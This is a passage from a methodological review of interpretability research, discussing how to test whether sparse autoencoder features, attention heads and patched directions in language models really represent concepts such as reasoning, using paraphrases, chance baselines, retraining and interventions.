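In some cases, the evidence that a feature follows the words is convincing. One feature in Gemma-3-4B is active on "I" in "First, I need to" at the start of a solution that adds Olivia's 7 marbles to the 2 she finds. It is about equally active in "First, I need to wipe the table". It does not activate on a paraphrase of the solution that adds the same marbles in the same order but begins "Start by noting". Because the paraphrase keeps all the arithmetic, the missing phrase is the best explanation for the feature's inactivity.

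Other false positives depend on what counts as reasoning. In one, a person assembling a bookshelf works out which board goes at the bottom by looking for holes near the edge. The paper treats this as non-reasoning, although its own definition of reasoning includes deliberative planning. Another is a recipe in which dough needs to rest until it doubles in size. That is an error for a reasoning feature, but it would be a correct detection for a feature about conditions that must hold before the next step.

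The paraphrases can also lose the reasoning. In one original passage, the writer plans how to answer a question about the ethics of AI. The supposed paraphrase only states that the risks are greatest during data collection, so a feature for planning an answer should be inactive on the paraphrase.

A few counterexamples, even sound ones, show only that a feature has exceptions. Gemini can write 50 paraphrases for one feature over ten rounds, and a feature that missed just 6% of paraphrases would more likely than not miss at least three of those 50. But in three quarters of the 153 cases for which the paper reports the number of rounds, the feature failed within two rounds, which implies that it missed at least three in ten paraphrases. Gemini's paraphrases were meant to make the features fail, so the rate on ordinary text could be much lower.

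The lack of a positive control matters even more at this stage, because if no feature passes, either none of them represents reasoning or the test is too strict for any to pass.

The researchers limit their conclusions to single features selected by comparing reasoning with other text. They acknowledge that reasoning and its cue words often appear together, and that a feature may respond to both. Their definition of a genuine reasoning feature excludes such mixtures. They add that information about reasoning may be spread over many features or encoded nonlinearly, in which case no single feature would pass even if the model represented reasoning well.

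### How often a feature misses

To estimate how common the failures are, a researcher needs new texts that were not designed to make the feature fail. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 excerpts that activate a feature and asked for ten similar texts. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it. They applied this to a sparse autoencoder with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability, about 94% were active on more than half of the new texts. The other 82 were active on half or fewer, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer.

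The study includes controls that the reasoning experiments lack. People rated how well each text matched a feature's examples without knowing the text's source. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. They rated every text written for a different feature as unrelated or weakly related. The low sensitivity scores therefore seem to reflect failures of the features rather than poorly generated texts.

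Similar texts usually contain similar words, so a feature that detects only the word "watermelon" would score well on the study's test, because nearly all new texts modelled on its examples would mention watermelons. The study also left out features that are rare or need a long context, which may include many of the more abstract ones. Running the same test on paraphrases that avoid the original words would show how often features still activate without those words.

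Tian and colleagues avoided using feature labels, because a text written from a wrong label may fail to activate the feature even if the feature is reliable. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature labeled "third-person singular verbs". Texts based on this label didn't activate the feature, which actually detects the word "Hates" in film titles.

### Why sparsity can favour a cue

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why a sparse autoencoder might keep a cue word and lose the reasoning that comes with it. They model an activation on reasoning text as

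h = a v + b g

The direction v stands for a stable cue, such as "wait", which always has strength a. The vector g stands for the varied content of the reasoning. It spreads at random over n other directions, all at right angles, and its average squared length is 1. The energy of a component is its squared length, so the varied part, bg, has an average energy of b².

The model assumes that the autoencoder has already learned every one of these directions perfectly. It only has to choose the activations z that minimise

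(squared reconstruction error) + λ × (sum of |z_i|)

The second term is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its strength. Because the directions are at right angles, each activation has a separate solution. This solution is the true value moved towards zero by λ/2, or zero if the true value is smaller than λ/2.

Suppose a = b = 1 and λ = 0.2, so the cut-off is 0.1. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.9 and keeps 81% of its energy, however large n is. The varied part has the same energy spread over n directions, so the typical value in each is 1/√n, which is 0.1 for 100 directions and 0.025 for 1,600. With 1,600 directions, nearly every value falls below the cut-off and becomes zero.

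The theorem gives an upper bound on the share of the varied energy that survives on average:

recovered share ≤ 2φ(u)/u, where u = λ√n / (2b)

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The proof also contains an exact formula, in which Φ(u) is the area under the curve to the left of u:

recovered share = 2[(1 + u²)(1 − Φ(u)) − uφ(u)]

| Varied directions (n) | u | Upper bound | Exact share |
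|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 48% | 15% |
| 1,600 | 4 | 0.007% | 0.0006% |

Autoencoders that keep only a fixed number of the largest activations have a similar bias. With 1,600 varied directions and ten activations to keep, they preserve at most 11% of the varied energy on average, according to the paper's bound.

The result depends on the varied content using all its directions at once. If each text instead used only four of the 1,600 directions, each at strength 0.5, the total energy would still be 1, but each value would shrink only to 0.4, and 64% of the energy would survive. So the penalty suppresses content that is spread thinly within each text, but content that only varies from text to text can survive. The theorem doesn't establish which description fits reasoning in a real model, and the researchers call their analysis stylised. If reasoning is spread thinly within each text, failing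 to find a reasoning feature is stronger evidence of a limit in the autoencoder than of missing reasoning in the model.

### Amplifying three candidates

In a supplementary test, Ma and colleagues amplified the top three s1K candidates in layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B, one at a time. They added each feature's direction at twice its highest activation on reasoning text. The model then answered AIME 2024 (30 competition mathematics problems) and GPQA Diamond (difficult multiple-choice science questions).

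| Test | No feature amplified | Feature 1053 | Feature 0 | Feature 578 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 37.9% | 13.6% | 20.2% | 33.3% |

None of the features improved the scores, but this is weak evidence about what they represent. The AIME scores changed by two, five and zero problems. On GPQA, two of the scores fell below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests the intervention disrupted the model's answers in general. Amplifying a real reasoning feature that strongly might do the same. An improvement wouldn't have settled the question either. As the paper points out, earlier researchers raised scores on similar problems by inserting the word "wait" when a model was about to stop reasoning.

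### One word with several senses

Words with several senses allow the opposite of a paraphrase test, because the word can stay the same while its meaning changes. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues ran this test in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025), using 1,112 pairs of contexts that share a word. The word has the same sense in half the pairs and different senses in the other half, such as the "space" where astronauts walk and the "space" between someone's teeth. For each pair, they checked whether the most active feature at the word was the same in both contexts.

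The table shows how often it was the same for three publicly available autoencoders.

| Model | Word has the same sense | Word has different senses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 94% | 62% |
| Pythia-70M | 72% | 68% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 74% | 70% |

For Pythia and Gemma, the sense of the word made almost no difference to which feature was most active. In GPT-2 Small it made a clear difference, but most pairs with different senses still had the same top feature. Both columns are necessary, because an autoencoder that activated features at random would almost never have the same top feature twice and would appear to distinguish the senses perfectly. The study also found that features differ more often between senses in later layers of GPT-2 Small, but this is hard to interpret because an autoencoder that was simply less consistent would show the same change.

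The most active feature may represent the word itself, while weaker features carry its sense. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that a group of features can carry a word's sense. The researchers studied features of the matrix that converts a model's final vector into token scores, not features of the model's activations. For each sense of a word such as "bug", they chose the eight features whose contributions to the word's score best distinguished that sense in labelled examples. They then assigned each new context to the sense whose eight features contributed most. These assignments were correct 80% to 92% of the time in three models, compared with about 41% when they shuffled the labels before choosing the features.

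An autoencoder can also merge senses that the model keeps apart. *MetaSAEs* (2026) describes a feature in Gemma 2 9B that responded to both baked cookies and browser cookies. After a change to the autoencoder's training, the two senses had separate features. So when a feature fails to distinguish two senses of a word, the model may still distinguish them.

Checking only which features are active can miss differences in how active they are. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) listed the 80 most active units for each of four parts of speech. All four lists shared about 38% of their units for neurons and 18% for autoencoder features. But some shared units had clearly different activation ranges for different parts of speech, so a shared unit may still help to tell them apart.

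These tests keep one word fixed, but the words around it change along with its meaning. A feature that distinguishes the two uses of "space" may be responding to "astronauts" and "teeth" rather than to the meaning of "space". The sentence "The astronaut left a space between the boxes" would help separate these explanations, because it uses "space" to mean a gap but includes a word associated with outer space.

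### Concepts that occur together

In ordinary text, a researcher can't easily control how often a cue accompanies a concept. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated about 383,000 sentences from a grammar that let them control how often concepts occurred together. For example, they could make scientific sentences positive more often than sentences on other subjects, as in "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings". Each sentence has a known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They trained several types of autoencoder on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B for these sentences, and measured how closely the best single feature for each concept followed that concept.

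Most methods got worse once the correlation between two concepts rose above about 0.5, including classifiers trained on the correct labels, although these did better than the autoencoders overall. In theory, a few sentences in which one concept appears without the other are enough to distinguish the two, but in practice most methods needed more.

A phrase and a concept can easily have a correlation of 0.5. Suppose half the sentences in a collection describe a required wait. If "for an hour before" appears in 80% of those sentences and 20% of the others, its correlation with the concept is 0.6. Someone studying feature F could calculate this correlation before training an autoencoder or choosing examples, and add sentences that contain the phrase or the concept without the other.

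The experiment also supports the idea that one concept can be spread over many features. Most features followed only one concept, but predicting a concept well took at least ten features. This fits Ma and colleagues' caution about judging reasoning from single features.

Features that followed only one concept still affected others when amplified. For each concept, Mueller and colleagues amplified the feature that influenced it most and measured the effects with classifiers on the model's last layer. Even when the concepts were almost uncorrelated in the training sentences, the effect on the intended concept averaged 0.25 to 0.33 times the combined effect on the others. They set each feature to five times its maximum activation, so smaller changes might have been more selective.

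The grammar separates concepts from one another but not from the words that express them. It conveys positive sentiment with words from fixed lists, such as "successful" and "praised", so a feature that detected those words would follow positive sentiment almost perfectly in these sentences. Testing whether the features also respond to sentences that express approval without any listed word would show whether they follow more than the vocabulary.

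## Comparing a link with what chance would produce

Some results that look like evidence for a concept would turn up in almost any set of features. In a dictionary of 100,000 features, a few will match nearly any concept by accident, and ordinary text has enough structure that even an untrained network yields features with readable descriptions. Researchers can measure this by repeating the analysis on something that lacks the property they want to claim. This gives them a null, the result to expect if the claim is false.

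*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to emotion, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number. The paper reports a similar result for BERT, an older language model, after randomising all its weights. Several components of the activations correlated with the sentiment of film reviews at the usual significance level. Correcting for the number of tests should remove those correlations. The harder cases are effects that are well above chance but no larger than those in a random network.

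Different baselines test different explanations.

| Baseline | How to make it | What the result may come from if it fails the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | Randomise the weights and repeat the whole analysis | The input text or the model's architecture |
| Random feature directions | Fix part of the autoencoder at random values and train the rest | The size of the dictionary and the flexibility of the trained part |
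| New training seed | Retrain the autoencoder from another random start | One particular training run |
| Shuffled labels | Assign the concept labels to texts at random | Accidental matches |
| Simple clustering | Put each activation into one of many groups | Activations that form clusters without being sums of features |

A comparison with shuffled labels is often too easy to pass. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks that solve physics equations, reports that every smoothly varying quantity passed this test, because shuffling destroyed the smoothness. The paper therefore uses untrained networks and networks trained on other equations as its null. Text has a similar problem because neighbouring words usually share a topic. Shuffling labels between whole documents, rather than between words, would preserve this pattern.

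### Earlier disputes over attention and probes

In 2019, researchers argued over whether attention weights explain a model's output. Jain and Wallace, in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied tasks such as sentiment classification and found that the weights often correlated only weakly with other measures of a word's importance. They could also construct very different weights that left a prediction almost unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that constructing weights separately for each example doesn't show that a trained model could have used them. As baselines, they retrained models with new seeds to measure how much the weights normally vary, and fixed all weights at equal values to test whether a task needed attention. Some tasks did not, so results on those tasks could not settle the dispute.

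Hewitt and Liang addressed a similar problem with probes, which are classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same type of probe to predict it. The labels follow no rule, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. They then calculated

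selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose one probe predicts parts of speech with 97% accuracy and random labels with 90%, while another scores 95% and 70%. The second is less accurate, but its selectivity, the gap between the two scores, is 25 points rather than 7, so its accuracy depends less on memorising words. Hewitt and Liang found that some popular probes had low selectivity. Later researchers limited how much a probe could learn. In amnesic probing, they also removed the property from the activations and checked whether the model's behaviour changed.

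### Features from an untrained model

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. In one version, each weight matrix contained random numbers with the same mean and variance as the original. A language model then described each feature from texts that activated it. To score each description, a language model used it to judge whether the words marked in a text were the ones that activated the feature.

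In the largest model, descriptions of features from the trained and randomised versions scored about equally well across the layers, but in the smallest models the randomised versions scored noticeably lower. Heap and colleagues also ran the trained model on noise, giving each word a new random vector every time it appeared. Descriptions of the resulting features scored close to chance.

The noise control suggests how an untrained model can produce readable features. Even with random weights, a network always starts from the same vector for "watermelon", so the word leaves a similar trace wherever it appears. An autoencoder can find this trace, and the description "the word watermelon" will score well. More generally, suppose the input is a sum of a few active features, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the feature directions and z lists their activations. A layer that multiplies x by a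 random matrix W produces

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the same few features are active. Real layers are not linear, but in toy experiments a small random network preserved this structure. Some random networks also seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

They also looked for a measure of "abstractness", meaning how far a feature goes beyond individual words. As a rough substitute, they used the entropy measure that Andrylie and colleagues applied to languages, but calculated it across tokens, so a feature active on only one token scores 0. Entropy rose in later layers of trained models and stayed low in randomised ones. But it was also high in the noise control, where the features could hardly have been abstract. The measure can also understate abstractness, since a feature that is active only on "bank",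 and only in texts about rivers, scores 0 despite depending on context. A better measure would have to test features on new wording.

According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers accepted the result but thought that the method of describing and scoring features explained part of it. This fits the entropy results, since features for single words are easy to describe. Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score is not enough to show that autoencoders learn more from trained models than from random ones.

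### Partly random features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder. An autoencoder's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder holds the feature directions. The researchers fixed the encoder at random values in one version and the decoder in another, and trained the rest. In a third version, they let the decoder directions move only slightly, so that each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

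The best partly random version scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder. The table shows three other tests on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Probing measures how accurately the single best feature predicts a concept. Causal editing tests whether changing features can, for example, change the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan while its answer for the language Parisians speak remains French.

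| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's main comparisons, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing, use the best baseline for each test. No single baseline matched the trained autoencoder on every test. Across two models, three layers and two types of autoencoder, fully trained autoencoders did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

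The editing scores also look closer than they are. Each score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The version with a fixed random decoder therefore does barely better than making no edit. In a later layer of the same model, every version, including the fully trained one, scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the test could hardly have distinguished good features from random ones there.

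The version that did best on editing is also less random than it sounds. A direction of length 1 that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a component of length 0.6 in a learned direction. That is large compared with the similarity of about 0.02 that two random directions typically have in 2,304 dimensions, so training can still change the direction substantially.

The probing result is harder to dismiss. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of features, some will track a concept by chance. Anyone who searches a dictionary for the feature that best separates two types of text should therefore run the same search on a partly random dictionary. They also trained four types of autoencoder on artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Three types explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the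 features, nearly all of them common. The fourth recovered 43% of the features.

Part of the problem may lie in the tests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited a standard set of benchmarks and concluded that two of them should not be used to evaluate autoencoders. Korznikov and colleagues likewise present their results as a criticism of current evaluation rather than a judgment of autoencoders.

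### Training the autoencoder again

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting values. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in another, once by comparing encoders and once by comparing decoders. A feature counted as shared if both comparisons gave the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two autoencoders for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30% of their features. Smaller autoencoders for Pythia-160M shared 42%. Even with nine runs, about 35% of the features in a run had no match in any other.

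Many unmatched features have convincing descriptions. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary has a similarity to it of only 0.10 and responds to short pieces of longer words. A convincing description therefore does not guarantee that a second run would find the same feature.

Researchers can look again for the invented link from feature F to feature G only if both features reappear. If each had a 30% chance, independently of the other, both would reappear in 9% of new runs. All three features in a chain would reappear in under 3%. The real chances depend on which features are involved. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

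The unstable features were active less often, and removing them changed the model's predictions much less than removing stable features did, even when the researchers removed four times as many to allow for their rarity. They were also more likely to follow surface patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features. But stability doesn't show that a feature represents a concept, since many stable features respond to single words, and a feature that responds to the phrase "for an hour before" could reappear in every run.

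If F fails to reappear, the link may still be real. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different runs occupy much the same part of activation space but divide it differently. A new run might replace F with two features, one for waiting times and one for instructions, that together contribute to G. Testing the link between groups of features would then make more sense than testing it between F and G alone.

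If both features reappear, the link still needs its own test, because Paulo and Belrose compared only features. A researcher would have to find the features that match F and G in the new dictionaries, recalculate the connection between them, and check whether it still ranks among the strongest. This is a weaker test than retraining the language model itself, as Olah and colleagues did in their toy study of interference, because it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

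The share of matching features also depends heavily on dictionary size. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports matches for 92% of 512 features, 87% of 4,096 and 54% of 32,768, although the number of matched features rose from 470 to 17,856. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports 93% for a dictionary of only 15 features. A figure such as 30% therefore depends on the particular autoencoder as well as the model, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends reporting it alongside the reconstruction error.

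Transcoders, whose features serve as nodes in attribution graphs, have the same problem. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, two runs shared about 9,800 features in dictionaries of 32,000, and only 22,000 in dictionaries of a million. At most sizes, more than half of the shared features closely matched single neurons. With one training method, many of the other features stayed close to their random starting directions. A link between two features that each match a neuron is therefore more likely to reappear in another run than a link between two that don't. A researcher can also check a link between neuron-matching features in the original model, without a transcoder.

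### Four heads among 192

Chance can also make two lists of heads overlap. Two random lists of a and b heads, drawn from a model's N heads, will share ab/N heads on average. *Borrowed Geometry* (Bektursun, 2026) provides a useful example for calculating how unlikely a larger overlap would be by chance.

Bektursun studied the 192 heads in six layers of Gemma 4 31B, first scoring each head on how strongly it attends to matching words in 95 English sentences. The 38 heads that scored more than 1.5 times the average made up the top group. Bektursun then froze the six layers, attached small input and output layers, and trained these on four tasks without language: copying strings of bits, looking up stored items, adding binary numbers and predicting a pattern that evolves by a fixed rule. Bektursun removed each head in turn to find the one or two that mattered most for each task. Four of these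 heads were also in the top group for English.

If the four heads were a random draw from the 192, the probability that all of them would be in the top group is

(38/192) × (37/191) × (36/190) × (35/189) = 0.0013

This assumes that there was only one way to run the test, but Bektursun could also have used other scores, such as attention to the previous word, or another cut-off for the top group. To allow for this, Bektursun shuffled the English scores among the heads 10,000 times and each time took the best result across three scores and three cut-offs. The probability of a match as good as the real one arising by chance was then 0.013, ten times the original figure.

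Another correction is necessary because the four tasks had actually picked out five heads. The fifth ranked 114th of 192 on the English score. The probability that at least four of five random heads are in the top 38 is

[C(38,4) × 154 + C(38,5)] / C(192,5) = 0.006

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k heads from n. Bektursun reports this figure too, but not the two corrections together. With the loosest cut-off, a top group of 50, the same formula gives 0.017. A free choice among three scores could roughly triple that, to about 0.05. The overlap is still suggestive, since chance would put only about one of the five heads in the top group, but it is much less striking than 0.0013 implies.

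All these calculations treat every head as equally likely to matter. The four heads come from two of the six layers. If heads in those layers tend both to match words and to be important for any task, the lists would overlap even if the two properties were unrelated within a layer. Shuffling scores only within each layer would test this. The size of a head's output could also explain the overlap. In a separate robot-control task, removing one of the four heads did 3.2 times as much damage as removing a low-scoring head from the same layer, but only 1.2 times as much as removing a head with a similar output size.

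Even an overlap that survives these corrections would show only that the same heads matter in both settings. When Bektursun moved the output of a single head from one example of a non-language task to another, the model's answers did not change accordingly. The study therefore does not establish whether the heads perform the same computation on English and on bits.

*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) uses a stricter null for a group of copying heads. For each head, it finds others in the same layer that also attend to names and write strongly at the final position, and it builds 200 control groups from them. No control group came close to the selected heads' effect. This gives a p-value of 1/201, or about 0.005, the lowest that 200 control groups can produce.

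A matched null can also show that a test is too weak. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) ranks heads in a model that handles images and text, and finds that two settings share 85 of their top 100 heads. In several such comparisons, removing the heads specific to one setting did no more damage than removing random heads from the same layers. Removing equally small groups of shared heads had no detectable effect either, so these results don't establish that only the shared heads matter.

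## Testing a link by changing the model's activity

Rewritten texts and comparisons with chance can show what a feature detects, but to learn whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the feature or head and see how the output changes. They can do this in several ways, each of which supports a different claim.

### What each intervention can show

| Intervention | What a clear effect shows | What it leaves open |
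|---|---|---|
| Removing a component (ablation) | The model needs it on these texts | What information it carries |
| Restoring its normal activity after removal | Its activity at those positions is enough to repair this prompt | Whether it carries a computation or only keeps the context intact |
| Steering a feature | The feature can push the output | Whether the model normally uses it in this way |
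| Steering a feature only inside a head's QK circuit | The feature affects where the head attends | What the feature represents |
| Moving activity to another prompt | The activity has an effect in a new context | Whether it carries the computation, the answer or general traces of the first prompt |

Steering inside the QK circuit isolates the cause most narrowly. In the "Aunt Sally" test by Kamath and colleagues, the model must have stopped predicting "Sally" because its attention changed. Removing the features from the residual stream would also have removed them from the input to later MLP layers, so the cause would have been unclear.

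With any of these interventions, the researcher also has to vary the wording to tell whether a link depends on a concept or on a shared word pattern. For example, the researcher could remove feature F both from sentences that require a wait and from sentences that contain the phrase "for an hour before" without requiring one.

### When other heads compensate

A component can be important even if ablating it has little effect, because others may compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this in factual recall, where removing one attention layer caused another to compensate. The models had been trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and would have been an obvious reason for backups to develop. The study also found that late MLP layers lower the score of the most likely token. This could explain some of the compensation, since these layers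 may lower the score less when an earlier layer's contribution to it is removed.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured how much other components compensate when a single head's output is replaced, using ordinary text that included a million tokens for Pythia-1B. It compared what the head adds directly to the correct token's logit with how far that logit falls after the replacement. If a head adds 2 but replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.5, other components have made up the remaining 1.5. Many heads in later layers showed this self-repair, though it was imperfect.

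Compensation probably also explains why Kamath and colleagues needed to steer fewer than half as many heads in the "Aunt Sally" test once they had frozen the attention patterns of the others. Researchers who want to describe the mechanism need to freeze the other patterns, so that they measure only what the chosen heads contribute by themselves. If they want to know how much they would have to change to control the model in practice, they should leave everything free to respond.

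### Moving a computation to another prompt

A head can be necessary for a task, contain readable information about it, and repair a prompt when restored, yet still not carry the computation it is labeled with. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested this in versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts asked for five kinds of single-step computation: arithmetic, number comparisons, digit properties (such as odd or even), dates, and clock times.

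Quirke first removed heads to find those that mattered much more for one kind of prompt than for the others. Removing a set of five heads had a clearly selective effect in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt kind, which included factual questions as a sixth kind. Simple classifiers could also identify the kind of prompt from the selected heads' outputs, with 76–93% accuracy. Quirke then removed the heads again and restored their normal activity at either the prompt's tokens or the answer's tokens, to find out when the model needed them.

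The final test patched a head's activity from a source prompt into a target prompt. Suppose the target asks what time it is three hours before 4:00, and the source asks the same about three hours after 4:00. If the head carries the operation "add", the model should answer 7:00 instead of 1:00. But 7:00 could also become more likely because the patch carries that answer, or because it carries general traces of the source prompt. A second source, "two hours before 9:00", would help distinguish these explanations, since its answer is also 7:00 but it requires subtraction.

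Quirke used controls of this type. Some sources had the same answer as the target but required a different computation, and others required the same computation but differed in surface form. Quirke also tested random changes of similar size, and counted a transfer as successful only if it had a larger effect than the matched controls and changed which answer the model ranked first.

The heads for clock times in Qwen looked promising because removing the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of correct answers by 1.875 nats on clock-time prompts and by at most 0.486 nats on any other kind of prompt. The most selective head, L0H0, was needed while the model read the prompt. Restoring it at that stage repaired 82% of the damage from its removal, while restoring it at the answer repaired only 6%.

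When Quirke copied the activity of attention head L0H0 from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209, making that answer about 3.4 times as likely. But when both prompts required the same computation, the log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.338, making it about 3.8 times as likely. Even impossible answers became more likely. The copied activity evidently carried something general about the source prompt rather than information specific to addition.

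Other heads had little effect or the wrong one.

| Head | Damage repaired at the prompt | Change in log-probability of the source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times, L0H0 | 82% | +1.209 (control: +1.338) |
| Llama, digits, L0H5 | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons, L8H11 | 95% | −0.21 |
| Mistral, dates, L25H12 | 102% | +0.001 |

Some heads mattered only at the answer. Restoring Qwen's main arithmetic head there repaired all the damage, while restoring it at the prompt repaired 2%. The head seems to support the right answer after the model has largely worked it out. "Arithmetic head" would be a poor label, though, because the damage to exact answers was about as large on other prompts, mainly those about clock times.

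Quirke checked whether the method could detect a transfer that does occur, since these negative results would otherwise mean little. He added a known function vector to Qwen's activity on prompts that did not fully specify the task, and success rose from 27% to 80%. But the same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite, and the head tests also used explicit requests. A second check used a tiny transformer trained to add and subtract single digits. In one of three training runs, the model stored the requested operation in a compact state, and changing that state switched the operation 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the strongest random change. The other two runs formed no such state, so they could not test the method.

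The main gap is therefore that nobody has shown the method could detect a head that carries one operation when the target prompt explicitly requests another. In the clock example, the target still contains the word "before", which every unpatched head can read. A single head might carry the operation but have too little influence to change the answer. The transfer of "child" between translation prompts in Llama-2-7b used the outputs of 80 heads at once. L0H0 is also an unlikely place to find a computation, because a head in the first layer receives only the tokens themselves.

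Quirke lists other limitations. The full set of transfer controls covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation. The tests used 25 prompts with fixed templates for each kind of computation, and many transfer results have no confidence intervals. The main tests left out MLP layers and directions in the residual stream.

Another experiment on Qwen did use the residual stream, with two-step problems such as (a + b) × c. Quirke found a direction that clearly separated inner addition from inner subtraction. Adding it never produced the other operation's answer in 32 attempts to change addition to subtraction and 32 to do the reverse, which makes a true success rate above about 11% unlikely. However, on these problems the intervention strongly affected the output for only one of those two changes. A similar attempt on Llama failed before the test could begin. The study shows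 that the first three kinds of evidence do not guarantee the fourth, but it does not show that these models lack a computation that could transfer.

### When part of a state does more than the whole

Patching can also succeed for the wrong reason, particularly when researchers patch a single direction that they have trained to change the output. Distributed alignment search (DAS), a common way to train such a direction, adjusts it until copying the activity along it from a source prompt makes the model answer as the source requires.

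In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) use a network of three hidden units to explain the problem. For an input x, the units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the network returns x. The first unit never affects the output, and the second is always zero.

Suppose a researcher patches the direction halfway between the first two units, from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. The runs differ along this direction because the first unit differs. The patch adds 2 to both units, changing the state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch works only by activating the second unit, which is normally inactive, even though the result makes the direction appear to carry the input.

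Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small on the Alice-and-Bob task. A trained direction in the MLP of layer 8 reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, whereas patching the whole MLP increased it by 8%. When they kept only the part of the direction that can affect the MLP's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. In the same check, a direction in the residual stream reduced the preference by 140.7%, which reverses it on average, and still reduced it by 127.5% after they removed the part with no effect.

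In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They regard such directions as real facts about how a network represents information, and they argue that the check also rejects valid directions. In the three-unit network, the third unit carries the input, yet patching only the part of its direction that affects the output gives 1.8 instead of 5.

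This result depends on leaving the remaining part of the direction shorter than length 1. Rescaling it to length 1 brings the valid direction's output back to 5, but the misleading direction also gives 5. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect and the valid one only 20%. So the check fails to identify the valid direction in this network, with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction between the two directions artificial in their toy example, because rotating the hidden units swaps their roles.

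The two groups also disagree about GPT-2. The MLP direction changed which name the model chose only 4.2% of the time, and Wu and colleagues take this as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues reply in effect that several components share the task, so one can matter even if it doesn't change the answer on its own. For someone who wants to know what the model normally does, the more important result is that copying everything in that MLP layer did not move the answer in the expected direction.

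Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, made this comparison at 18,221 places in six small models. At 16,489 of them (90%), the direction found by DAS changed the output significantly more than copying the whole state did. They show that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the state pushes the output the opposite way.

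For example, suppose the difference between two states is (1, 0) and the output is the sum of the two coordinates. Copying the whole difference raises the output by 1. Copying only the part along the direction that bisects the angle between (1, 0) and (1, 1) raises it by 1.207, and copying the remaining part lowers it by 0.207. The extra effect comes from moving the second coordinate, which is the same in both states.

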